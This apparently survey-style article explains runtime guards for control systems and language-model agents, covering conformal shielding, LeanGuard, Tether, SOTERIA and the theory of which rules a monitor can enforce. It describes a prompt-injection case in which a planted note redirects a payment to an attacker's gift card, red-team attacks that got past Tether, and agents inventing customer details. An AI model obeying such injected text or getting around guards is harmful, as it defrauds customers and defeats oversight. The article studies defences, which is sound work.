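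If the network gives 0.20 to two free cells, 0.50 to three, 0.25 to four and 0.05 to five, the predicted set is {2, 3, 4}.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, the score for its true distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the predicted set contains the true distance. This holds even if the network's own probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets.

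### A guard for several states at once

In June 2025, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* introduced a guard that uses these sets. It starts from an ordinary guard with a permitted set *P*(*s*) for each state *s*. For a predicted set *C*, it allows only the actions that are permitted in every state in *C*:

allowed(*C*) = the intersection of *P*(*s*) over all *s* in *C*.

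The cart's highest permitted speed is 1 with two free cells and 2 with three or four, so the guard allows speed 1 at most. This is safe as long as the true distance is two, three or four cells.

If the cart is already moving at speed 3 and appears to have two free cells, the guard permits no speed at all, a situation the paper calls *stuck*. The cart may really have four free cells, in which case slowing to 2 would be safe. In the cart's case, braking as hard as possible can always serve as the fallback, because it is permitted in every safe state.

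Other systems have no such action. The paper's main example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway and, in the model, moves forward at every step. It has to turn right if it is on the far left and pointing left, and left if it is on the far right and pointing right. When the predicted set contains both states, no single steering command would keep it on the taxiway in both. A real aircraft could stop, take another picture or alert a person, but the study leaves these fallbacks out.

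### What the 95 percent covers

The argument about the ranking requires the calibration images and the new image to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. A moving system can break this condition because its own choices determine what it sees next. In the taxiing study, the calibration images came from random positions, but a guarded aircraft's positions depend on its earlier steering. The paper suggests repeatedly collecting new calibration images with the guard on and recalibrating. It leaves open whether that would produce a guarantee, so even the safety of a single guarded step remains unproved.

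The coverage is also an average over all images. Suppose 5 percent of the calibration images show the cart close to the drop. If the predicted sets contained the true state for only 80 percent of those images and for all of the others, the average coverage would still be 99 percent. All the misses would then occur close to the drop, where they do the most harm.

The chance of a miss also grows over a run. If it is 1 percent at each step, the standard *union bound* limits the chance of at least one miss to the sum over all steps. Over 100 steps that sum is 100 percent, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed it. If the misses were independent, at least one would occur in 63 percent of runs. Misses may instead cluster, because glare from a low sun lasts for many images. Fewer runs would then contain a miss, but those runs would contain several. We cannot tell from the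 coverage figure which is the case. A miss need not cause a fall, but the guard no longer rules one out.

To limit the total to 1 percent in this way, the engineer needs an error rate of 0.01 percent per step. That takes at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the rank in step 3 is higher than the number of scores, so the predicted set has to include every state.

### The taxiing experiment

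In the study, a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway stood in for the aircraft. Its camera took 5,500 images, and 825 of them (15 percent) were used for calibration. The network sorted each image into one of 15 states, each combining one of five positions across the taxiway with one of three headings. The robot could go straight, turn left or turn right, and it carried out the chosen command 90 percent of the time. The study tried coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent on runs of up to 30 steps. To compute the results, it replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each true state led to each predicted set in the test images.

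The conformal guard generally led to fewer failures than an ordinary guard that relied on the network's best guess. At 95 percent coverage, it also completed more runs. At the higher coverage levels, the predicted sets grew and enough runs got stuck that the conformal guard completed fewer than the ordinary guard.

Scarbro and Mangal later tested the same guard with their own controller in 200 runs of 20 steps each. At 99.5 percent coverage, 12.5 percent of runs failed, 85.5 percent got stuck and 2 percent succeeded. At 95 percent coverage, none got stuck, but 75 percent failed. A 5 percent error rate means an average of one miss per 20-step run, so a high failure rate is unsurprising.

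### Keeping track of the possible states

The conformal guard uses only the latest image, although earlier ones can narrow down the state. Suppose the cart's sensor is never off by more than one cell and reports three free cells, so the cart has two, three or four. The cart then moves one cell, which leaves one, two or three, and the sensor reports three again. On its own, the second report allows two, three or four, but only two and three fit both reports.

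*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a guard that tracks the set of states the system could be in. It allows an action only if the system can still stay safe whichever set results. The designer has to know which movements and reports are possible, but not how likely they are. If the model includes every possible movement, the system is guaranteed never to reach a forbidden state, however long it runs. The guarantee still holds if the model also includes movements that never happen, but the guard is then stricter.

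Carr and colleagues tested the guard on six tasks in small grid worlds. During 5,000 training episodes with one common learning algorithm, the unguarded system broke the safety rule in 3,153 episodes on average, and the guarded system never did. In one task, the system has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot, and it can see only nearby cells. The guard blocks moves that are too risky given where the robot might be, and the system can use its turn to scan the whole grid instead. The scan shrinks the set of possible states, so the guard allows more moves.

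This method works poorly with a neural network, which can mistake many states for many others, if only rarely, so its report of the state rules out very little. The guard treats a state with a 49 percent probability the same as one with a 0.01 percent probability, so it soon has to satisfy conflicting demands. On data from a real taxiing network, Scarbro and Mangal found no starting point from which this guard could guarantee safety.

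### Beliefs and intervals

A *belief* assigns a probability to each state, given everything the system has done and observed. After each action, the world model predicts a probability *y*(*s*) for every state *s*. When the network then reports *o*, the new belief is

*b*(*s*) = *Z*(*o* | *s*) · *y*(*s*) / Σ *Z*(*o* | *r*) · *y*(*r*), summed over all states *r*,

where *Z*(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the network reports *o* when the true state is *s*.

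Suppose the cart is standing still and is equally likely to be at the edge or one cell before it. The network reports "one free cell" 80 percent of the time when there is one and 30 percent of the time when there is none. After one such report, the probability of a free cell is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or 73 percent. After a second, it is 88 percent.

The second step assumes that the network's errors in the two images are independent. If dirt on the lens caused the first wrong report, it will probably cause the second one too, and the cart's confidence will rise even though the second image added no information.

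Like the gust rate earlier, the error rates are only estimates, so Scarbro and Mangal replace each with a Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated from images with known states. They also prove their guarantee for rates that vary within the intervals from step to step. Their worked example fits the standing cart. The probability of a free cell is between 0.4 and 0.6 before the report. The network reports "one free cell" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if there is one, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if there is none. The lowest possible belief after the report is

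0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. The guard allows an action only if it is permitted with at least a probability β under every belief in this range. Speed 1 is permitted only if there is a free cell, so the guard allows it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to track, so the guard encloses it in a simpler set defined by the lowest and highest probability of each state. The guarantee still holds, but the guard becomes stricter.

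Unlike conformal coverage, the error rate in a state does not depend on how often the policy visits that state. The method can therefore still work under a new policy, although some changes may go undetected when a state covers a range of positions. It works in snow only if the error rates there still lie within the intervals.

The guarantee depends on intervals computed from the data, which all contain the true rates with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent. If they do, the system stays in its safe set for *H* steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^*H*, where γ is the lowest probability that a permitted action keeps it there. With γ = 1, as in the experiments, and β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability is 36 percent over 20 steps and 0.6 percent over 100. Guaranteeing 99 percent over 100 steps requires a β of about 0.9999. If the network is often unsure, a guard that strict would seldom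 find an action it could allow.

Scarbro and Mangal compared several guards on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, at the setting with the fewest failures:

| Task | States / possible reports | Interval guard | Belief from single estimates | Set of possible states | Latest report only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
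| Aircraft taxiing | 16 / 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 9 / 91 | 8.5 / 91.5 |
| Avoiding obstacles in a grid | 50 / 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 82 / 82 | Too slow | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Crossing a grid with limited fuel | 344 / 29 | Too slow | 0 / 84 | Too many sets | 0 / 97.5 |

In the taxiing task, the two guards on the right failed least only because they blocked almost every run. The interval guard failed less often than the one with single estimates and completed 53 percent of the runs. But when Scarbro and Mangal chose the settings for the most completed runs, the simpler belief guard did better, completing 63 percent. In the fuel task, a lenient guard that used only the latest report completed 97 percent of runs and failed in 3 percent. The choice of guard hardly mattered where each report almost identifies the state,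 as in the pole task.

The figures are also noisy. In the taxiing task, the interval guard failed in 34 percent of runs at β = 0.95 but in only 25.5 percent at the more lenient 0.90. Chance may explain much of this difference, and choosing the best of nine thresholds after the runs makes the results look better than new runs would. The measured failure rates are well within what the guarantee allows, but a taxiing system that leaves its safe limits in a quarter of its runs is far from usable, and the guard can't supply information that the camera did not capture.

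### Proofs with an image generator

Engineers can also supply the missing description of the images with an *image generator*, a network trained to produce camera images from a few numbers. Some numbers give the state, such as the aircraft's position and heading, and others control details such as the light. Engineers can feed the generator's output into the perception network and treat the two as one network, which has perhaps four inputs instead of 230,400. A verifier can then try to prove that the estimated position is nearly right for all inputs within given ranges. If the engineers add the controller and the equations of motion, the verifier can try to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

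Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It doesn't establish that the generator can produce every image the real camera might record, and a generator trained on sunny days may never produce an image of a wet taxiway. It also doesn't establish that the image generated for a given position matches what the camera would record there. Engineers can test for both problems by comparing generated images with real ones, but they can't rule them out that way. The generator also adds layers, which loosen the verifier's bounds, so the method suits small images and small networks.

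### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can compare each new image with the training data and trigger the fallback if the image looks too different. Engineers can use conformal prediction to limit false alarms, for example to 1 percent of familiar images. No similar limit exists for missed detections, because setting one would require a representative sample of everything unfamiliar the system might meet. A detector that catches snow and fog in tests may miss a new kind of road sign. The perception network can also misread an image that looks familiar, such as one where a parked car hides most of a pedestrian.

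The guard can also check the reports against the world model. If the cart moves one cell and the reported distance rises from three to six, at least one report is wrong, and the cart should brake. The guard can do this without interpreting images, but it can't detect a constant error. If the camera always reports three cells too many, a cart moving at speed 1 receives the reports 9, 8, 7 and 6, which fit its motion, while the true distances are 6, 5, 4 and 3.

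## Can the actions of language-model agents be limited in this way?

A guard for a language-model agent can often avoid misreading images, because the facts it needs are in a database. The agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests such as "exchange item 12 in order 4071 and charge the difference to gift card 88". Each argument has a name and a type, so a program can compare the order number with the shop's records. The program can also log everything the agent does. The state then consists mostly of database and log entries, which the guard can read exactly.

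Free text is much harder to limit because an agent can promise a refund, for example, in more ways than anyone can list. Token masking can force a tool call into the right format, but the call may still be forbidden at that moment.

Another advantage of tool calls is that an agent can nearly always choose not to make one, whereas the cart could end up in a state with no permitted speed. If doing nothing is safe, the guard doesn't have to look ahead and needs hardly any world model. The exceptions are rules that require a later action, such as reading a file back after changing it.

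### One exchange, step by step

LeanGuard, a guard that Sankar and colleagues presented in November 2026, applies these ideas to shops, airlines and phone companies. Suppose a customer wants to exchange an item. The agent looks up the order, and the result contains a note in which an attacker instructs the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card and claims that the customer already approved this.

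1. The agent follows the note and proposes an exchange with that gift card. The guard intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's software.
2. A program called the *adapter* takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. The guard combines them with its own journal of earlier calls and confirmations. Together they form the *trusted evidence*. The planted note is not part of it.
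3. The guard evaluates the rules. The order belongs to the customer, but the gift card isn't on the account, and the journal contains no confirmation of this exchange. The guard denies the call.
4. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".
5. The customer confirms on a separate, trusted screen, and the agent sends a corrected call. The guard allows it and records it in the journal, and only then does the shop's software carry it out.

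A confirmation is valid for one use and only for the exact call the customer saw, so the agent can't get approval for one card and then charge another. The guard records the call in a journal before the call runs. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, this record keeps the agent from trying again and exchanging the item twice.

The policy has three kinds of rule. A *permit* makes a type of call possible in principle, a *requirement* states a condition that must hold, and a *forbid* rules a call out. The guard allows a call exactly when

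(at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (no rule produced an error).

The system refuses any action that has no permit. The last condition covers missing or malformed data. Without it, a rule such as "the order is not cancelled" might count as satisfied when the database has no status for the order.

Rules can also refer to the past through three operators. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the last relevant event, ONCE that it happened at some earlier time, and SINCE that a condition has held ever since some event. For example, a rule can use ONCE to require that the agent has read an order before changing it. A rule can also be restricted to a time window or to events about the same order, so that reading one order doesn't allow the agent to change another.

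### What the theorem covers

Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of these rules in the program that evaluates them and, independently, in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They prove in Lean that the two definitions agree for every possible history. Any call the guard allows therefore satisfies the policy, and the system carries out only calls the guard has allowed.

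The guarantee for the shop still depends on the two earlier premises, that the evidence is faithful and that the agent cannot bypass the guard. The second premise fails if, for example, the agent finds a password that lets it edit the database directly.

The proof rules out bugs in the rule evaluator, but it doesn't cover the adapter, the choice of rules, or the step that turns a conversation into a recorded confirmation. In the experiments, the adapter failed on 72 calls because of a problem with price precision. The guard stopped those calls because it treats an error as a denial.

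### What the guard stopped and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The policies for its shop, airline and phone company have 45 rules for 43 tools. Without the guard, at least 33 forbidden calls ran, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. None ran with it. The zero follows from the design, because the same rules decide which calls run and which count as violations, so the guard's drawbacks are more informative.

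The agents completed 72.7 percent of the tasks without a guard. They completed 68.9 percent with a guard that told them only that a call had not run, and 70.9 percent with feedback on the failed rules. The drop from 72.7 to 70.9 percent is small enough to be chance. The loss came from the shop tasks, where success fell by 7.9 percentage points even with feedback. One possible cause is a rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule applied to 158 of the stopped calls.

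The second benchmark, DTap, tests attacks by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker feeds the agent malicious instructions. The attacker either puts them in the request to the agent (a direct attack) or hides them in data the agent reads (an indirect attack).

| Measure on DTap | No guard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
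| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The fall from 53.1 to 12.5 percent occurred because the agents in this test were allowed to read the customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. An agent with only these permissions can't book a trip for an attacker or for a customer. In travel, finance and law, successful direct attacks and completed harmless tasks both fell to zero, as they would with a guard that refused every change. About half of the lost harmless tasks were medical ones in which the guard had refused to register the patient.

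Telecom is a fairer test because its harmless tasks rarely require changes. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, with no loss of performance on harmless tasks. But these agents couldn't change anything either, so we can't tell from this experiment how many attacks would succeed against agents that can make changes.

In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guard, the harm was in the agent's reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. The agent changed nothing through its tools. For customer-service and travel attacks that needed only a harmful reply, the guard lowered the success rate from 41.0 to 30.2 percent.

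### Why a judge still found violations

Sankar and colleagues also asked a language model to read the τ²-bench conversations and look for breaches of the written policy. This judge flagged 9.7 percent of unguarded conversations and 6.5 percent of those guarded with feedback. The guard had approved every call in the latter, so the two disagreed about 97 calls in 88 conversations:

| Reason for the disagreement | Calls |
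|---|---|
| The guard had a recorded confirmation, but the judge saw no consent in the conversation | 38 |
| The guard used facts the judge couldn't see, such as a phone line being abroad | 22 |
| The formal policy has no rule on the matter | 34 |
| The call only read data | 3 |

The judge was wrong about at least some of the first two groups. It was the largest of the five models tested and also graded its own conversations, so it was not an independent expert. Some of the confirmations were also wrong, because the experiment used another call to a language model in place of the trusted screen. That call sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly, for instance by leaving out the customer's limit on the payment, and the guard then applied its rules correctly to a false record.

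The 34 calls without a formal rule show how the formal policy can differ from the written one. The written policy restricts when an agent may transfer a customer to a human, but the formal rules don't cover this. Other calls in this group broke no written rule. In some of these, the judge objected to the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests.

A language model drafted the formal rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The review matters because a wrong rule can look well formed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such safeguards, cites a benchmark on translating plain language into a formal planning language. Although 96.1 percent of translations were grammatically valid, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got the meaning right in only 24.8 percent of cases, and the best specially trained model in 34.2 percent. Newer models may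 do much better, but a proof still can't detect a mistranslated rule.

### When a language model supplies the evidence

Some of the facts a guard depends on aren't in any database. To stop an agent from sending money to an account number planted in an email, the guard has to check whether the number came from the user or from the email. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer such questions, but restricts its answers to a fixed list of values. Ordinary code then applies the rules to these values.

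Because there are finitely many possible values, a program called Z3 can check the rules in advance by searching for a combination of values for which they allow a call that a security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the designers revise the rules. If none exists, the rules meet the requirement for every combination. The guarantee still depends on the language model choosing the right values. It may misjudge the state, as in the previous section, and here an attacker may word the email to cause that error.

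ActGov nevertheless did well in tests with four models. On the benchmark AgentDyn, at most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without a guard, and on AgentDojo none succeeded. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by up to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. The rules also transferred poorly between benchmarks. On AgentDyn, one model completed 60 percent of harmless tasks with rules developed for that benchmark and 10 percent with rules developed for AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with the AgentDojo rules, because they blocked almost everything.

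### Shell commands and hidden side effects

A coding agent often has a tool that can run any command on a computer. The text of a command may not show what it will do, since a command that starts a script can do anything the script does. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because it can't determine their effects.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system, and holds back all network requests, before deciding whether to allow the command's effects. The system records the *system calls*, which are the program's requests to the operating system to open a file, send data and so on. From these it infers simple actions such as "copy file A to file B" and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, the system applies the file changes and sends the network requests. Otherwise it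 discards both.

The policy attaches a label to each file and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent may read a confidential list of servers but must not send it to an outside website:

1. The agent uploads a harmless report. The file is public, so the upload goes through.
2. The agent copies the server list over the report. Copying is allowed, but the report is now labelled sensitive.
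3. The agent repeats the upload command from step 1, and the guard blocks it.

The first and third commands are identical, so no list of forbidden commands could block one and allow the other. The labels also stay attached to the data through any number of intermediate files.

System calls don't show exactly what a program does with the data it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as if it may contain data from the first. This is safer but causes false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the disk counts as reading the secret ones.

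Sistla and colleagues prove seven statements about their policy of 24 rules, including that secret data never leaves the local network. The proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, but they are about the inferred actions, so they hold for the real computer only if Tether infers the actions correctly, which nobody has proved. When another language model tried to get around an early version, 40 percent of its attacks succeeded, partly because Tether missed some ways of linking files. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded, but the test had only ten tasks.

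In recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. A language-model monitor from the coding tool Claude Code caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When the monitor also received Tether's policy, it caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and blocked 3.5 percent of the harmless runs.

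The researchers achieved the perfect score after refining the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so new attacks may succeed more often. "Within its scope" excludes background processes and database queries, which Tether can block but not analyse. It also excludes attacks that only a judgement of meaning could detect, such as harmful changes to code the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other require such a judgement.

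Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden if attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks, a guard with these rates stops all 10 and about 465 harmless runs.

### Simple checks can raise task success

A guard can help an agent complete its task by blocking a forbidden action that would have made the task fail. In τ²-bench, the airline's cancellation tool checks little more than whether the booking exists. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success, but the task fails because the final database is wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78 percent of the small model GPT-4o mini's failures were silent in this way.

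In July 2026 they reported tests of four short programs, each checking one airline rule against the database before a call runs. With these checks, the model's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repetition with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks the model solved in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent.

Almost all the benefit came from the cancellation check. It intervened 161 times, each time against a call that the benchmark's reference solution also avoids. In one task, the customer tells a false story to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the checks solved this task in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. The baggage check was right in only two of its 42 interventions. It always gave the same result for the same case, but its rule was wrong.

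The benefit of extra checks also depends on the tools. The shop's tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden calls, so the checks add little there. On eight shop tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with the checks, a difference that could be due to chance. LeanGuard's results fit this pattern, with a loss on the shop tasks and a small gain on the airline tasks.

More capable models may need the checks less. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. They also used the same tasks to write and test the checks. Their system lets a call through if a check crashes, so a bug in a check can allow a call that LeanGuard would block.

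### Checking the plan before the first call

An agent can also follow the rules at every step and still reach a dead end. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent first write a plan in a small programming language. The plan is like a flowchart, with tool calls as steps and conditions at the branches.

Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it follows the policy. In one example, a plan looks up a booking, checks that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't already flown, so Dafny rejects the plan, and the agent has to repair it before making any calls.

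Checking a plan with Dafny covers rules that require a later action. For example, Dafny can reject a plan in which a successful path writes a file without reading it back afterwards. A guard that approves calls one by one can't make the agent do that later read.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and sometimes Dafny can't verify the plan within eight retries, so Soteria also checks each call at runtime. If it blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan to find another way to proceed.

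He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Soteria's agents committed no violations, which again follows from the runtime check. A task counts as a safe success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the test, the results were:

| Tasks | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, best of three other guards | Safe success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guard | Cost per task, Soteria |
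|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Across all models and benchmarks, Soteria had on average 1.7 times the safe success rate of the best alternative. When violations are ignored, Opus with Soteria also completed more of the airline and shop tasks than the unguarded agent, but fewer of the file tasks (18.6 percent compared with 30.2 percent). Soteria cost more to run in the customer conversations because the agent writes a new plan after every message from the customer.

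A verified plan did little to prevent violations on its own, because the proof covers only the plan and the model could still depart from the plan when it acted. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts, and none once the runtime check was on.

He and colleagues also corrected some of their formal rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The zero therefore applies to rules they had adjusted after seeing what the agents did.

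### Does blocking unsafe actions lead to safe completion?

One study that Dantas and colleagues highlight in their survey seems to contradict these gains. A guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to blocked agents finding other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of the result as very low because nobody has replicated it.

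The figures come from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two small models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The guard was not a fixed set of rules. The same language model that proposed an action also judged it, in a separate step with the policy in its instructions. The 94 percent is the result for one model in the shop tasks. The outcomes with and without the guard were:

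| Model and tasks | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, guard | Unsafe success, no guard | Unsafe success, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 percent without a guard, so blocking didn't cause the low figures. The most common violation was inventing a customer's details instead of asking for them. In Sah and colleagues' example, a customer hesitates to share personal data, and the agent logs in as "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. That agent had no guard, so it wasn't trying to get around a block.

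The guard also let many violations through. In the shop tasks with the 94 percent figure, the agent still completed 20.9 percent of tasks unsafely, almost as many as without it. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check that every identifier in a call came from an earlier tool result, similar to LeanGuard's use of trusted evidence. Their guarded agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because of an added planning step. Reddy and colleagues' airline checks require no extra model calls.

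The study therefore doesn't show that reliable blocking makes safe completion impossible, and the results of Soteria and the airline checks count against that idea. It does illustrate that agents often fail to find a workable next step after a refusal. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly ran into the same check and failed all five attempts.

LeanGuard's agents had similar trouble. They met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5 percent of cases after a bare refusal, and in 9.1 percent after a refusal with feedback. A higher figure isn't always better, because some of the refused actions were forbidden outright or already done.

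Sankar and colleagues also tested whether a program could correct refused calls. For 252 calls refused because of a wrong argument, the program searched for a small change that the policy allows, such as refunding the original payment method instead of another one. It found one in 88 cases, typically within 2 milliseconds, each with a proof that the policy permits the new call. The program ran only on recorded conversations, so the agents never received these corrections. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them.

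## Which limits can no runtime check enforce?

Whether a guard that can only refuse outputs can enforce a rule depends on the form of the rule. Such a guard can stop a shop's agent from paying twice, but it can't make an agent that has stopped working send a receipt.

### Safety and liveness

A *run* is the finite or infinite sequence of everything a system does. A *property* is a rule that each run satisfies or violates regardless of other runs.

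- A *safety property* is one for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
- A *liveness property* is one for which every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"The agent never pays more than $500" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a payment of $600 can undo the violation. "The agent eventually replies" is a liveness property, because a reply could still come after any number of steps. "The agent eventually replies and never pays more than $500" is neither, but it combines one of each. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

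### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He showed in three steps that they can enforce only safety properties:

1. The monitor observes a single run, so the rule must judge each run on its own.
2. The monitor can't see the future. If the run so far is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor must halt it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might end before that step. Every continuation of an unacceptable beginning must therefore be unacceptable too.
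3. The monitor can halt a run only after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up in some finite beginning.

A runtime monitor cannot enforce secrecy. Whether a reply reveals a customer's credit score depends on what the agent would have replied if the score had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two internal states for this, but it also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

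The other steps rule out enforcing the limit "every customer who pays gets the service". After a payment, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller may then do nothing.

Runtime monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is 60 steps of the program, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, but the customer still isn't served.

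A gate that refuses invalid steps can reduce a language-model agent's errors, but it can't prevent omissions, because it has nothing to refuse when the agent skips a step. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), agents carried out multi-step projects, such as a purchase, while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and repeated others. One large model completed 38 percent of projects without error with only the conversation, 55 percent with an accurate checklist, and 84 percent with an explicit instruction at each turn. The figure rose to 98 percent when a gate also refused steps that were finished, cancelled or not yet possible.

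### Monitors that delay or insert actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines a stronger kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions of its own. Such a monitor can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", which is not a safety property. It holds back each payment but reports to the program that the payment has gone through. If the program then confirms, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation together; otherwise it never releases the payment.

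Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every *renewal property*, as long as a program can check whether a finite run satisfies the property and the property allows doing nothing. A property is a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. A run that satisfies the payment rule always reaches another moment when no payment is waiting, and the monitor can then release everything it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the rule that a database must complete each transaction it starts.

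The method fails if obligations overlap forever. Suppose each confirmation covers only one payment, and the agent always makes a new payment before it confirms the previous one: payment 1, payment 2, confirmation 1, payment 3, confirmation 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first payment at least one is always unconfirmed, so a monitor that has to preserve the order of the actions can never release them. Ligatti and colleagues give the same example with a program that opens and closes resources.

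The monitor must also be able to let the program continue as if an action had happened when it hasn't. It can't do this with an email if the program needs the recipient's reply to continue.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Agents often act through tools whose effects are immediate and permanent, such as bank transfers. *What Can Be Enforced?*, the theoretical study of agent guards from July 2026, proves that no guard over such actions can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" without interfering with agents that comply. The guard has to decide when the agent proposes the payment:

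- If the guard allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the guard can't take the money back.
- If the guard blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed in the next step. Replacing the payment with a different action interferes just as much.

Designers can instead change the rule to a safety property, such as "No payment without an earlier confirmation." The customer-service guard LeanGuard enforces rules of this kind. "Every payment is confirmed within the next three actions" is also a safety property, but it achieves less. If the guard refuses a third action that isn't the confirmation and the agent then gives up, the payment stays unconfirmed.

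### What can a guard enforce if its facts are right?

The first theorem in *What Can Be Enforced?* assumes that the guard always gets correct answers to the factual questions in its rules, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. Under this assumption, the guard can prevent every violation without altering any compliant run if and only if both the rule is a safety property that at least one run satisfies and the guard's memory is sufficient to tell after each action whether the run is still acceptable.

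If both conditions hold, the guard tracks the run and refuses any action that would make the run unacceptable. If the rule is not a safety property, there is a violating run whose every finite beginning could have continued into a run that complies. The guard has to allow each action in this violating run, because each could belong to a run that complies, so it allows the whole violation. A guard that makes random choices has the same limit.

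### Can a program check the rules in advance?

A rule that can never block anything probably contains a mistake, so whoever writes a rule may want to check that it can block something. For some rule languages, no program can do this check for every rule. Suppose rules may use two counters that go up and down, and may test whether a counter is zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a rule can run one step of a program each time the agent acts, and count as violated when the program halts. This rule can block something only if the program halts. No algorithm can determine whether every program halts, which is known as the *halting problem*, so the check on rules is undecidable too. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the guard only has to run one step each time the agent acts.

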